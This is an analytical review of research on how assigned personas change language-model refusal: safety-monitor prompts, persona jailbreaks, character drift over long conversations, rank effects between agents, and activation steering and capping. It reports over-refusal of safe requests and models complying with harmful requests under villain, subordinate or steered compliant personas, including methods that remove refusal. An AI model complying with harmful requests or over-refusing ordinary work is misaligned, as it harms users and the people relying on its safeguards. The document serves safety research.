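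The two reasoning models had refusal rates of 0.0 to 0.5 per cent under every prompt, which Hu and colleagues attribute to distillation having erased the original safety training. That is hard to reconcile with the results of Kim, Jin and colleagues (2026). *How Does the Thinking Step Influence Model Safety?* tested what appear to be the same two models without any persona or added defence, and counted responses containing stock refusal phrases. Both models refused 52 per cent of requests on JailbreakBench. On HarmBench, the Qwen version refused 37.5 per cent and the Llama version 46.5 per cent.

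Differences between the request sets and counting methods could explain only part of this gap. A more likely cause is that Hu and colleagues stopped every response after 256 tokens. A reasoning model may still be reasoning at that point, so any refusal at the end of its response would be cut off. The models also had to judge their own responses with a yes or no, which does not suit a model that reasons before it answers. The near-zero rates are therefore weak evidence that personas cannot affect refusal in reasoning models.

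### Identity or instructions

The full safety monitor text identifies the model as "a meticulous safety monitor and risk assessment specialist". It then says that this specialist evaluates each request for risks, explains why a harmful request is problematic, suggests safer alternatives, and keeps "firm boundaries against genuinely harmful content". These are rules for handling requests, although they are phrased as a description. The study has no condition that gives the model the same rules without mentioning a safety monitor, so it is unknown how much of the increase in refusals came from the identity and how much from the rules.

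The shortest version, "You are a safety monitor," contains no rules, so it could serve as half of a test. The other half would be the rules alone. Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, uses a design of this kind to study how personas and tasks combine, with four prompts: a baseline, the persona only, the task only, and both. Applied to refusal, with the safety rules in place of the task, it gives three quantities:

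- identity effect = refusal with identity only − baseline
- rule effect = refusal with rules only − baseline
- interaction = (refusal with both − baseline) − identity effect − rule effect

Suppose that a model refuses 55 per cent of harmful requests at baseline, 58 with the identity, 68 with the rules and 70 with both. Alone, the identity adds 3 points and the rules add 13. The interaction is −1, so the identity adds only 2 points once the rules are there. Other figures could show that the identity matters more than the rules, or that the rules work much better with an identity. Hu and colleagues' results are compatible with all of these patterns.

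Related evidence gives some reason to attribute the effect to the wording rather than the identity, although it comes from training, not prompts. In *Beyond Creed*, Zhang (2026) wrote the same core safety commitments in several forms and had a model generate example responses under each. Zhang fine-tuned three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) on 130 examples per form and measured refusals on 320 HarmBench requests.

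| Form of the safety text | Mean refusal rate | Change |
|---|---|---|
| No safety fine-tuning | 56.0% | |
| Twelve plain rules | 59.4% | +3.3 points |
| The rules as a creed that defines the assistant | 62.7% | +6.7 points |
| Similar commitments without identity language | 75.1% | +19.1 points |

The creed did better than the plain rules. Zhang also tested a version that kept much of the creed's substance but removed the identity, and it did much better still on all three models. That version was also more direct in style, so the comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of identity. The creed was also unusual, a fictional religion with a saint and twelve commandments, and an ordinary job title may work differently. Still, the experiment shows that when a model is safer under an assigned identity, the identity need not be the cause.

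A persona can also reduce refusal. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) put language models through classic psychology experiments, and the models refused much less often with either of the two personas tested than with no persona. Both personas included personality traits, so this study also can't separate the effect of having an identity from the effect of the traits. That would require testing a persona with no traits, such as a bare name.

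What the software company should write in the verifier's prompt depends on the answer. If the rules produce the effect, "Reject any change that exposes payment details" is the useful line, and "You are a sceptical safety monitor" adds no benefit and may reduce accuracy. Hu and colleagues' refusal tests also use requests for harmful help, and a verifier that refuses more of those will not necessarily find more faults in code.

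### The missing test for over-refusal

The study's three refusal datasets contain only harmful requests, so they do not show whether the safety monitor persona also made the model refuse more harmless ones. MT-Bench does not show this either, because its conversations are ordinary tasks and the personas matched to them are specialists such as the writer and the mathematician.

Ordinary benchmarks can fail to detect over-refusal. *Beyond the Prompt* (2026) reports on two defences that add safety text to a model's prompt. The defended models refused fewer than 1 per cent of questions on science, maths and coding benchmarks, but the defences raised refusals by 8 and 16 percentage points on XSTest, which includes safe requests with alarming wording. Zhang's finding that MMLU scores barely differed between his fine-tuned models therefore does not rule out over-refusal, although he argues that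 it does.

*PsychoSafe* (Barmina, Torrielli and colleagues, 2026) reports the missing measurement for a different safety prompt on a larger and newer model, Qwen3.5-27B. The long system prompt gave instructions for supportive refusals in five areas, such as self-harm and weapons. On XSTest, refusals of unsafe requests rose from 59.0 to 78.5 per cent (39 more out of 200), and refusals of safe requests rose from 13.2 to 24.0 per cent (27 more out of 250). The gap between the two rates widened from 46 to 55 percentage points, so the model distinguished harm somewhat better, but a large part of the change was a general increase in refusals.

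The prompt told the model to treat educational questions as harmless and to avoid overreacting to sensitive topics. Hu and colleagues' safety monitor has a similar clause about "avoiding unnecessary refusals for benign requests". Barmina and colleagues' result shows that such a clause may not be enough to prevent them.

### Does the authors' explanation fit their data?

Hu and colleagues explain their results by the stage of training at which a model acquires each skill. Factual knowledge and much of a model's maths and coding ability come mainly from pretraining, and in their account a persona interferes with these. Skills such as writing in a requested style, playing a role and refusing harmful requests come from instruction tuning and refusal training, and a persona strengthens them. They add that the effects grow with the amount of instruction tuning.

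The fall in MMLU accuracy on all five models supports the first half of this. The MT-Bench results are much less tidy. The explanation predicts that the matched persona raises scores in writing and roleplay and lowers them in maths and coding. The changes, in points out of ten, were:

| Model | Writing | Roleplay | Maths | Coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.10 | −0.15 | −0.65 |
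| Mistral-7B | −0.60 | −1.55 | −2.95 | −1.65 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | −0.15 | +1.08 | −0.17 | −1.15 |
| R1-Llama-8B | −0.25 | +0.05 | +0.05 | +0.60 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | −1.35 | −0.20 | −0.70 | +1.45 |

The prediction is right in 11 of 20 cases, when about 10 would be expected by chance. It is right in 9 of 12 cases for the three instruction-tuned models, but Mistral got worse in all eight MT-Bench categories, so its results in maths and coding match the prediction whatever caused the decline. Hu and colleagues list writing among the skills that personas consistently improve, yet the writer persona lowered the writing score on four of the five models. Each score comes from only ten conversations and many of these changes lie within the published margins, so the exceptions do not refute the explanation, and the confirmations are equally uncertain.

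Mistral's baseline is also odd. Its MMLU score is the lowest of the three instruction-tuned models, but its default MT-Bench score is the highest by more than a point, and it beats Qwen2.5-7B even in maths. Something other than the persona may be inflating that baseline, which would make the damage from the persona look larger than it is.

The refusal results pose a different problem for Hu and colleagues' account. If personas in general strengthened what refusal training taught, the average refusal rate across the twelve personas should have risen, but it did not. *How Persona Conditioning Changes Open-Ended Task Execution* (2026) compared performance on tasks from real user conversations with and without a persona. The persona improved expert-like behaviour and the usefulness of the finished work, but it also increased fabrication and made the model follow instructions less exactly. On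 Hu and colleagues' account, instruction following should have improved, because instruction tuning teaches it.

A more modest explanation, which fits at least as well, is that a persona moves the model towards whatever its text describes and, as a side effect, can change the model's answer when the choice is close. This would explain why a safety-monitor persona refuses more and a mathematician persona does not. It implies nothing about which stage of training matters. Behaviour alone cannot show how character and refusal are linked inside the model.

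### PRISM, a method for using a persona only where it helps

Since personas helped with some requests and hurt with others, Hu and colleagues built a system that decides for each request. PRISM (Persona Routing via Intent-based Self-Modeling) trains the model to imitate its own best answers in character, and to switch the imitation off elsewhere. It has five steps:

1. The model generates practice queries for each domain, such as maths or safety.
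2. It answers every query twice, once with the matched persona and once without.
3. It then judges which of its two answers is better. It sees the pair in both orders, and the persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
4. The researchers train a gate, a very small network that predicts from the query alone whether the persona's answer would win.
5. They train an adapter, a set of about 21 million extra parameters, to reproduce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

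The double comparison replaced an earlier version in which the model marked each answer separately. That version favoured long answers. On Mistral, the maths persona won 68 of 100 comparisons while its maths score on MT-Bench fell by almost three points.

The gate reads h(x), the model's internal representation of the query x after its first layer. In simplified form, the rule is:

R(x) = σ(W · h(x)); use the adapter if R(x) ≥ 0.5, otherwise use the original model

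W stands for the gate's trained weights, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The adapter changes only the later layers, so the gate receives the same input whether the adapter is on or off.

PRISM kept MMLU accuracy within half a point of the default on all five models. This is unsurprising on Qwen2.5-7B, because the gate sent only about 6 per cent of MMLU questions to the adapter and left the rest to the original model. It sent 73 to 78 per cent of the harmful requests to the adapter. The average MT-Bench score rose from 7.56 to 7.76 on Qwen, from 8.74 to 8.99 on Mistral and from 7.23 to 7.76 on Llama. If the published margins are standard errors, only Llama's gain is clearly larger than noise.

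The safety results are weaker than the claim in the paper's summary that safety alignment improved on all the models. PRISM raised the average refusal rate from 60.3 to 63.7 per cent on Qwen, about half the safety monitor's gain, and from 85.5 to 87.0 per cent on Mistral. It produced no gain on Llama, where the safety monitor added nine points. PRISM did very little on the two reasoning models because the gate sent at least 97 per cent of queries to the original model.

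The gate is not very accurate. It chose correctly 68.8 per cent of the time, on a set where always choosing the original model would have been correct 53 per cent of the time. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the personas in the experiments, although Hu and colleagues describe the method as needing no external models. A developer needs access to the model's parameters to install the adapter, which rules out models available only through a company's interface. Someone who already knows which requests are factual can get much of the benefit with less effort by leaving the persona out of those requests.

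All five models in the main results have only 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues say they have not tested PRISM at larger scales such as 70 billion. The losses on MMLU may not occur in larger models. On the 27-billion-parameter model that Barmina and colleagues used, MMLU accuracy was about 85 per cent with both the long safety prompt and a one-line helpful-assistant prompt. The safety prompt did lower the score on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a passage, from 62 to 57 per cent.

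## Refusal under an assigned character, from the first turn to the hundredth

Hu and colleagues tested refusal with single requests to models that had just received a persona. The company's verifier will work under its character for much longer, so its developers need to know how the character affects refusal at the start and whether the effect lasts. Early studies found that some personas made models refuse far less. A later experiment with conversations of more than 100 rounds found that characters fade and refusal moves back towards the model's default level. This shift is desirable if the character weakened refusal, but undesirable if the character strengthened it.

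### Toxic characters in early ChatGPT

Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023), in *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, gave 90 personas to gpt-3.5-turbo, the model then behind ChatGPT. Most were historical figures, twelve were common names, and nine were plain descriptions such as "a good person". The system prompt also told the model to copy the persona's style and word choice. The researchers asked for remarks about more than 120 subjects, including countries, religions and professions, mostly with prompts that invited negative remarks. They also had the model complete 2,000 unfinished phrases, and collected over half a million outputs in all.

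The researchers measured how often the model answered a provocative prompt instead of declining it. An automatic classifier scored each answer for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score among several answers to the same prompt.

| Persona | Provocative prompts answered | Toxicity of the answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13% | 0.11 |
| "A good person" | 17% | 0.06 |
| "A normal person" | 38% | 0.14 |
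| Business people | 52% | 0.15 |
| Sportspeople | 55% | 0.24 |
| Journalists | 70% | 0.29 |
| Dictators | 86% | 0.40 |
| "A bad person" | 96% | 0.62 |

The rise in toxicity under "a bad person" is hardly surprising, because the model did what the persona described. With a business person's character, the model answered four times as often as it did without a persona, but its answers were barely more toxic. Refusals can therefore fall without an equal rise in harm, and a study that counts only refusals can make a persona look more dangerous than it is. The toxicity score can miss harm because it detects abusive language, so a polite answer with dangerous instructions would score close to zero.

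In 2023, Shah and colleagues reported that a technique called persona modulation raised GPT-4's rate of harmful completions from 0.23 to 42.48 per cent.

Both results come from tests of models with older safety training, using personas that researchers chose or designed to bring out bad behaviour. They show that a persona can override much of a model's refusal training. They provide little evidence about personas that developers write for ordinary work, or about what happens after the first few exchanges.

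### Eight fictional characters and a hundred rounds

In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) tested seven models playing characters in much longer conversations. The models were two sizes each of Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama-Nemotron, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Each played eight fictional characters, including Michael Scott, the inept manager from *The Office*; the vampire Lestat de Lioncourt; and HAL 9000, the computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. Each model also held the same conversations without a character.

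The system prompt described the character and told the model, among other instructions, to stay in character and never reveal that it was an AI. Conversations were either persona-directed, with the user interviewing the character about its childhood, hobbies and hopes, or goal-oriented, with the user asking for recipes, travel plans and similar help. The goal-oriented questions came from a dataset of real user queries. Each conversation ran for 102 rounds of one user message and one reply, longer than 99.99 per cent of the conversations in WildChat, a large collection of real chatbot logs.

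Holding a fresh 100-round conversation before every test question would have cost too much. The researchers instead wrote each long conversation once, cut it at ten points, and attached every test question separately to each of the ten beginnings. The cut points follow a simple formula:

cut point i = ⌊i × 102 / 9⌋, for i = 0, 1, …, 9

The test points are rounds 0, 11, 22, 34 and so on up to 102, where round 0 is the usual test with no conversation before it. Each question goes to its own copy of the conversation, so no test question can influence another. The method therefore isolates the effect of length, but it does not test what happens when a user works towards a harmful request over many messages.

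The researchers measured refusal with the 450 questions of XSTest, which include both unsafe requests and safe ones that sound alarming. A second language model judged whether each answer contained an explicit refusal. One researcher checked 50 of these judgements and agreed with 98 per cent of them, so the count of refusals is probably reliable.

The refusal count does not measure whether the other answers were harmful. The judge was instructed to count mockery, digression and answers in a character's voice as attempts to answer, unless they clearly declined. Asked how to shoot a politician, the smallest Gemma model, playing Michael Scott, answered as if the question were about exposing the politician's failings. That reply gave no dangerous help, but under the judge's instructions it was not a refusal. The unsafe questions also vary in seriousness, and one only asks what kind of drug crack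 is.

#### At the first round

With no earlier conversation, models assigned a character refused fewer unsafe requests than the same models without one. The average gap was large, with a confidence interval reaching about 20 percentage points below the no-character level. The models with characters also refused safe requests more often, by up to about 15 points. They were therefore worse at telling safe and unsafe requests apart, which is a more serious fault than being uniformly stricter or more lenient.

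The effect depended heavily on the character. Averaged over the seven models, refusal of unsafe requests fell as low as about 40 per cent for Lestat and for Mary Sibley, a vengeful witch, but stayed above 70 per cent for HAL 9000 and when no character was assigned. Refusal of safe requests peaked at nearly 60 per cent for HAL and at no more than 40 per cent for any other character. HAL's description includes the catchphrase "I'm sorry, Dave. I'm afraid I can't do that", which may well have led the models to decline almost anything. If so, this supports the view that a persona moves a model towards whatever the persona's text describes.

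The instruction to stay in character may have contributed to the drop in refusals, because a model's usual refusal often mentions that it is an AI, and the instruction forbade this. Luz de Araujo and colleagues did not test the persona descriptions without the instruction, so their experiment cannot separate the effect of the descriptions from that of the instruction.

#### As the conversation went on

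The models kept to their assigned characters less well as the conversations went on. In goal-oriented conversations, ratings for knowledge, style and staying in character were significantly lower from about round 7, never recovered, and eventually fell by around two points on a five-point scale. In the interviews, the ratings became significantly worse only in the last rounds. The researchers also searched for patterns of words that distinguished a character's answers from the model's ordinary ones. After a full conversation they found 41 per cent fewer such patterns (95 per cent interval: 36.5 to 45.7), so the models were returning to their default behaviour rather than becoming erratic. The conversations took up less than three-quarters of each model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once), so the model could still process the system prompt.

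Models refused unsafe requests more often as they drifted out of character. The refusal rate was significantly higher at every later cut point than at round 0, with intervals extending to a rise of about 40 points, and it ended near or slightly above the rate with no character assigned. For example, the larger Gemma model, playing Lestat, at first answered a question about how to cause pain but refused outright after 102 rounds of interview.

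Refusals of safe requests fell roughly 10 points below their starting level in goal-oriented conversations and rose by a similar amount in the interviews. One safe question was how to stage a massacre for a television programme. Playing Mary Sibley, the larger Gemma model answered it at the start but refused after the full interview.

Luz de Araujo and colleagues suggest that the persona description is diluted as the conversation grows, so the model's original tendencies take over. This fits the overall trend but not the difference between the two kinds of conversation. Characters faded more in goal-oriented conversations, so refusal should have recovered more there. Instead, the models refused more unsafe requests after long interviews, where the characters lasted better. Something besides fading must therefore have made them cautious, possibly the abrupt change of subject. A question about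 drugs or killing may seem more suspicious after 100 friendly questions about someone's life than after 100 unrelated tasks.

Larger models lost fewer refusals of unsafe requests when assigned a character. The researchers grouped the models into three sizes, with Gemini as the largest. Each step up in size narrowed the gap between refusal rates with and without a character by about 5 points (interval: 2.2 to 8.0) and reduced the change between the first and last rounds by about 9 points (interval: 3.9 to 13.6). The paper claims that size helps with safe requests too, but its regression gives a coefficient of +4.5 for them. If the researchers calculated that gap in the same direction as the others, characters caused more needless refusals in larger models.

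### Drift in both directions

Suppose that a model refuses b per cent of harmful requests by default and r(0) per cent when it has just received a character. If the character's influence fades over the conversation, refusal after k rounds is roughly

r(k) = b + w(k) × (r(0) − b)

where w(k) is the share of the character's influence that remains, from 1 at the start towards 0. This is a simplification, since it leaves out the separate effect of the kind of conversation, but it shows why fading works in both directions.

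If a model refuses 60 per cent of harmful requests by default, a villain persona that starts at 40 per cent would refuse 50 per cent once half its influence is gone, and 60 per cent when none is left. A safety monitor persona that starts at 67 per cent, about the level Hu and colleagues measured on Qwen2.5-7B, would drop to 63.5 and then to 60. The villain would become safer over time and the safety monitor less safe, although neither developer had changed anything. The fading would also remove some of the safety monitor's needless refusals, if it had any.

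The second half of this is an inference, since none of the eight characters was a safety persona and no result in the study shows protection wearing off. It is still the more cautious assumption for a developer, because the ratings, personality tests and word patterns moved towards the default for every character. Workplace roles may fade less than fictional ones, because a code reviewer's behaviour is closer to the model's default than a vampire's, and the reviewer's daily tasks keep reinforcing the role. The interviews reinforced the fictional characters in a similar way, and those characters lasted longer.

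The experiment also does not show whether rules fade along with the character. Models with characters were slightly worse in most rounds at following precise instructions, such as a requirement to use certain kinds of words. But those instructions came in the user's latest message, whereas "Never approve untested code" is in the system prompt, at the start of the conversation.

The verifier's work resembles the goal-oriented conversations, in which characters faded fastest. The company could avoid most of the problem by starting a new conversation for each review, which returns the verifier to round 0. If the verifier needs the history, the company can use the method of Luz de Araujo and colleagues to cut a long review log at ten points, attach the same faulty change to each, and see whether the verifier becomes more likely to approve it as the log gets longer.

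### Opposite personalities, fewer refusals

In these studies, the characters that reduced refusal most were villains. In *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, two ordinary personalities had a similar effect in a task with no obviously harmful content. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B had to divide points between two groups of people. Psychologists use such tasks to test whether people favour their own group even when membership means nothing. In the textbook version, the groups differed only in whether they preferred the painter Klee or Kandinsky. In a second version, a coin flip assigned people to groups with nonsense names.

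The model often declined to take part, but refusals largely disappeared when one sentence in the system prompt gave it a persona, either warm and cooperative or sceptical and comfortable with disagreement. Each percentage below comes from 160 trials.

| Groups | Prompt names the experiment | No persona | Agreeable | Sceptical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klee and Kandinsky | No | 14.4% | 0.0% | 3.1% |
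| Klee and Kandinsky | Yes | 23.8% | 2.5% | 1.9% |
| Coin flip | No | 19.4% | 1.9% | 4.4% |
| Coin flip | Yes | 10.0% | 3.8% | 3.8% |

In the second row, refusals fell from 38 to 4 and 3. According to the paper, the model refused 5 to 12 times as often without a persona, but the ratio in the last row is less than three. The drop is still too large and too consistent to be chance.

The study's author, Joy Bose, cautions that the result covers only these two personas. Other evidence is mixed on whether assigning any persona at all makes a model more willing to answer. The persona "a normal person", which has very little personality, nearly tripled the share of provocative prompts that early ChatGPT answered. But in Hu and colleagues' study, personas other than the safety monitor barely changed average refusal of harmful requests.

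It is also unclear whether the model became less safe. Refusing to award points based on taste in painting prevents very little harm, so many of these refusals look like over-refusal, and a persona that removes them may simply make the model more useful. Researchers would have to give the same model clearly harmful requests under the same two personas to find out whether the persona assignment also weakens refusals that matter.

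Bose nearly missed the result because the software detected refusals by searching for stock phrases typed with straight apostrophes, while the model wrote curly ones. The software classified the refusals as unreadable answers until Bose corrected the list of phrases. A company that logs its agents' refusals this way could make the same mistake and conclude that an agent never refuses.

### Superiors, subordinates and unsafe requests

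Agents in a team receive requests from each other as well as from users, and their characters may imply that one outranks another. Vijjini, Manjunath and Chaturvedi (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?*, tested whether agents given subordinate characters are more likely to comply with unsafe requests. The question comes from Stanley Milgram's experiments of the 1960s, in which people gave what they believed were severe electric shocks to a stranger because an authority figure told them to.

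The researchers used 14 pairs of workplace roles, such as principal and teacher, head chef and sous chef, and lead developer and junior developer. These roles resemble the company's agents much more than a vampire does. Human judges agreed that 96.5 per cent of the resulting pairs of characters differed in status. One character then made a request from a set of requests that models should decline, and the pair talked for up to 15 turns. GPT-5 judged whether the other character had complied, counting partial compliance as compliance.

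| Model | Requester ranks lower | Requester ranks higher | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.0% | 9.0% | 2.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.1% | 11.5% | 3.4 points |
| Phi-3-Medium | 6.4% | 8.7% | 2.3 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 5.8% | 7.9% | 2.1 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.1% | 9.8% | 3.7 points |
| GPT-5 | 5.2% | 7.4% | 2.2 points |

Subordinate characters complied more often on all six models. The difference was small in absolute terms but sizeable in proportion. GPT-4.1, for example, complied about 60 per cent more often when the request came from a superior. No condition used equal ranks or omitted characters, so the gap could mean that a subordinate character weakens refusal, that a senior character strengthens it, or both.

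The measurement is rough for differences of this size. Human annotators agreed with the judge in only about 80 per cent of the conversations they checked. Errors that fall evenly on both conditions would mostly shrink the gap, but the judge reads the whole conversation and may treat a deferential answer as compliance. The study's rates for Qwen2.5-7B also change, from 8.1 and 11.5 per cent to 5.5 and 7.3 in a later comparison of model sizes. In the same comparison, the gap almost disappears on Mistral's 24-billion-parameter model, which complied 2.4 per cent of the time with a lower-ranking requester and 2.2 with a higher-ranking one. An effect in the same direction on six models deserves some weight, but its size is uncertain and it may be smaller on larger models.

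The effect of rank did not fade noticeably within these short conversations. Compliance fell slightly between the fifth turn and the fifteenth, but the gap stayed almost the same, and on Llama-3.1-8B it was 2.0 points at both turns. This doesn't contradict the fading of fictional characters, because 15 turns is early in a 100-round conversation, and in this experiment each message from the other character is a reminder of who outranks whom.

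Vijjini and colleagues also tried to control the effect by defining harmful compliance in the prompt and telling the agents to show none of it. GPT-5's compliance dropped to 0.2 per cent with a lower-ranking requester and 0.3 with a higher-ranking one, so the instruction affected compliance far more than rank had. The smaller open-weight models responded less. Llama-3.1-8B still complied with 5.3 and 6.8 per cent of requests, and Qwen2.5-7B with 6.0 and 8.2. The researchers did not measure how many harmless requests the instructed agents refused, so part of GPT-5's improvement may be over-refusal. The result gives the company a reason to write down what the executor must decline even when the architect asks for it, and to test whether the executor obeys on the company's own model.

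## How character and refusal interact inside the model

Some characters make models refuse less often, but counting refusals doesn't show why. The character might erase what refusal training taught, or the model might still detect that a request is harmful and answer anyway. This matters to the company because a safeguard that is still present can in principle be made to work again. With open-weight models, researchers can examine the numbers a model computes as it writes. They have found internal patterns that correspond to character and to refusal, and have begun to train safe characters into models directly.

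### Activations and directions

A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. After each layer, the model represents the token as a list of numbers called an activation. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each list. The model's parameters stay fixed after training, but activations change with every token the model reads or writes, so a persona in the system prompt can affect an answer only by changing activations.

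A trait such as calmness rarely corresponds to a single number in the list, so researchers compare averages. They give the model many prompts that bring out the trait and many that bring out its opposite, average the activations at one layer for each group, and subtract:

v = mean activation with the trait − mean activation with its opposite

The result, v, is a direction. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that they averaged (4, 1) under calm prompts and (1, 5) under angry ones. Subtracting the angry average from the calm one gives the direction (3, −4), or (0.6, −0.8) after scaling to a length of 1. To measure how calm a new activation is, one calculates its projection by multiplying each of its numbers by the matching number in the scaled direction and adding the results. The calm average has a projection of 1.6 and the angry average −3.4. A new activation of (2, 1) has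 a projection of 0.4, so it is closer to the calm average.

A projection shows only that a pattern and a trait occur together. To test whether the pattern affects behaviour, researchers use steering. They add a multiple of the direction to the activations while the model writes and check whether the answers change. The prompt and the parameters stay the same. Adding a large multiple can create activations that no prompt would produce, so a steered model may do things that a prompted one never does.

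### Where the default assistant sits among other characters

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, used this method on three open-weight models: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They listed 275 roles, from reviewer and lawyer to ghost and hive, and wrote five system prompts for each. With each prompt, the model answered 240 questions, such as how it views people who take credit for others' work, for a total of 1,200 answers per role. A separate model checked which answers were in character, and the researchers averaged the activations over those. They also averaged the activations over answers given with no role, or with an instruction such as "Respond as yourself".

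They then used principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most, to identify the main way the roles differ. In all three models, the first component had theatrical or fantastical characters such as the bard, the trickster and the ghost at one end, and the evaluator, reviewer and consultant at the other. The default assistant was almost at the reviewer end of this component and somewhere in the middle on the next nine.

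The researchers therefore defined the Assistant Axis as a direction of its own:

Assistant Axis = mean activation of the default assistant − mean activation of the role-playing characters

A high projection on this axis means the model is behaving much like its default assistant, and a low projection means it has moved into another character. The axis is a useful scale, but not necessarily the only one. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar contrast between assistant and roleplay, and explicitly treats it as a measurement scale rather than a unique assistant direction.

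Most of the company's characters are probably close to the assistant, because their jobs involve little that the assistant does not already do. "Reviewer" was among the five most assistant-like roles on both Qwen and Llama, as was "engineer" on Gemma. How close a persona is to the assistant may explain why personas such as a mathematician barely changed average refusal in Hu and colleagues' experiment, while a vampire and a witch lowered it sharply in the long-conversation study.

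A workplace persona seems to leave the assistant character in place and give it a job, at least on these models. Steering supports this. When a system prompt made Qwen a debugger, it still gave its name as Qwen. After the researchers steered it away from the assistant character, it introduced itself as Alex Carter, a software developer with over ten years of experience.

Lu and colleagues also tested 1,100 combinations of a harmful persona and a harmful request. The models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 per cent of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5 to 4.5 per cent for requests without a persona. Steering towards the assistant significantly reduced harmful answers but raised refusals only slightly, and only in some models. The steered models usually gave harmless answers instead. For example, when Llama was steered while playing an eco-extremist, it suggested boycotts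 and reports to regulators instead of sabotage.

Part of the axis exists before a model learns to be an assistant. Lu and colleagues steered the pretrained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B along it and had them complete phrases such as "My job is to". The completions then described the speaker more often as a therapist, consultant or similar helper, and less often as someone with a religious purpose. Later training seems to build the assistant partly from helpful human characters in the pretraining text. This makes Hu and colleagues' distinction between what a model learns in pretraining and what it learns afterwards less clear.

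### Which conversations move a model away

Lu and colleagues studied how a model's position changes over time by having other language models act as users in conversations of up to 15 turns. They ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects and gave the tested model no system prompt. The model stayed near the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing, but moved far towards the other end in therapy-like conversations and philosophical discussions about AI. All three tested models did this with all three simulated users.

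The user's latest message largely determined the model's position on the axis. A statistical summary of that message explained 53 to 77 per cent of the variation in the position of the next answer, but only about 10 per cent of the variation in how far the model moved from its previous answer. Requests for checklists, technical explanations and edits kept the model near the assistant. The model moved away when users disclosed emotional distress, asked for a particular literary voice, or pressed it to describe its own experience.

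One conversation shows both effects. The first message told Qwen to play an information broker who helps with insider trading, and its projection fell. Questions about the character's background lowered it further, while practical questions, such as how a hobby trader should do research, raised it. After enough practical questions, Qwen returned to its usual range and refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated runs, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones.

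This may explain why, in the previous section, fictional characters faded faster when users asked for practical help than when they interviewed the character. Practical requests are the kind that bring a model back to the assistant persona. This is also fairly encouraging for the verifier, since a code review is a bounded technical task. However, the coding conversations were short. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 models in much longer coding sessions with agents and found substantial persona drift in some of them. Shortening the conversation history did not reliably undo the drift.

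A model that moves away from the assistant end is more likely to give harmful answers, but it does not always do so. Lu and colleagues measured a model's position after a first exchange in one of the 275 roles, then asked 440 harmful questions. Harmful answers were very rare near the assistant end and became more frequent with distance from it. The correlation was 0.39 to 0.52, so distance accounts for only 15 to 27 per cent of the variation. For example, an angel and a demon are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gave more harmful answers.

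### Activation capping

Lu and colleagues used the axis to keep models from drifting. Their method, activation capping, sets a minimum projection and corrects an activation only when it falls below that minimum:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the activation, v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection of h onto v, and τ is the minimum projection. If τ is 5, an activation with a projection of 8 gives min(3, 0) = 0, so nothing changes. An activation with a projection of 3 gives min(−2, 0) = −2, so the formula adds 2v, which raises the projection to 5. The part of the activation perpendicular to the axis stays the same.

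The researchers set the minimum from a large collection of recorded answers and applied it at 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80. They report that this reduced harmful answers to the persona-based attacks by nearly 60 per cent without lowering overall performance on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, maths and emotional intelligence. Some settings slightly raised a few scores. In the insider-trading conversation, the capped Qwen still took on the role but offered legal alternatives or refused.

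Even after a 60 per cent reduction, roughly 26 to 35 per cent of attempts to get harmful answers would still have succeeded if the starting rate was between 65 and 89 per cent, as in the steering experiment. The researchers tried many combinations of layers and minimums and reported the best, apparently on the same tests they used to choose it, so the 60 per cent figure is probably somewhat too high. None of the four benchmarks measures over-refusal.

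Capping may also conflict with what a developer wants from a character. It restricts how far a model can move from the assistant, whatever the reason, so it should affect a novelist's villain as much as a harmful persona. It would probably have little effect on the company's three characters. Lu and colleagues did not test reasoning models or frontier models. Developers cannot apply capping or PRISM to models available only through a company's interface.

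### A compliant character and the refusal direction

The Assistant Axis measures how far a model is from its default character, but not how refusal changes as the model moves away from it. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (Zhong and Li, 2026) studies refusal directly in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Zhong and Li found one direction for a compliant character by comparing prompts that asked for compliance with prompts that did not, and another for refusal by comparing 450 harmful requests with 450 harmless ones.

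The compliance and refusal directions were only weakly opposed, even though a compliant model is one that does not refuse. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones, was −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen. The refusal direction was almost unrelated to a version of the Assistant Axis, with similarities of −0.12 in Llama and −0.06 in Qwen. This is consistent with Lu and colleagues' finding that pushing a model towards the assistant produced harmless answers more than refusals.

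Zhong and Li then strengthened the compliant direction while the models answered 313 harmful requests, and refusal fell sharply. To test whether the added character was responsible, they removed the component of the activation that lies along it:

h ← h − ⟨h, v̂⟩ v̂

The hat on v means the direction has length 1. In the earlier example, the activation (2, 1) has a projection of 0.4 on (0.6, −0.8). Subtracting 0.4 times the direction gives (1.76, 1.32), whose projection on that direction is zero. The subtraction leaves all other information in the activation unchanged.

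| Condition | Llama refused | Qwen refused |
|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Compliant character strengthened | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Strengthened, then removed at the same layer | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Strengthened, then removed two layers later | 85.9% | 75.7% |
| Strengthened, then removed four layers later | 49.8% | 38.3% |
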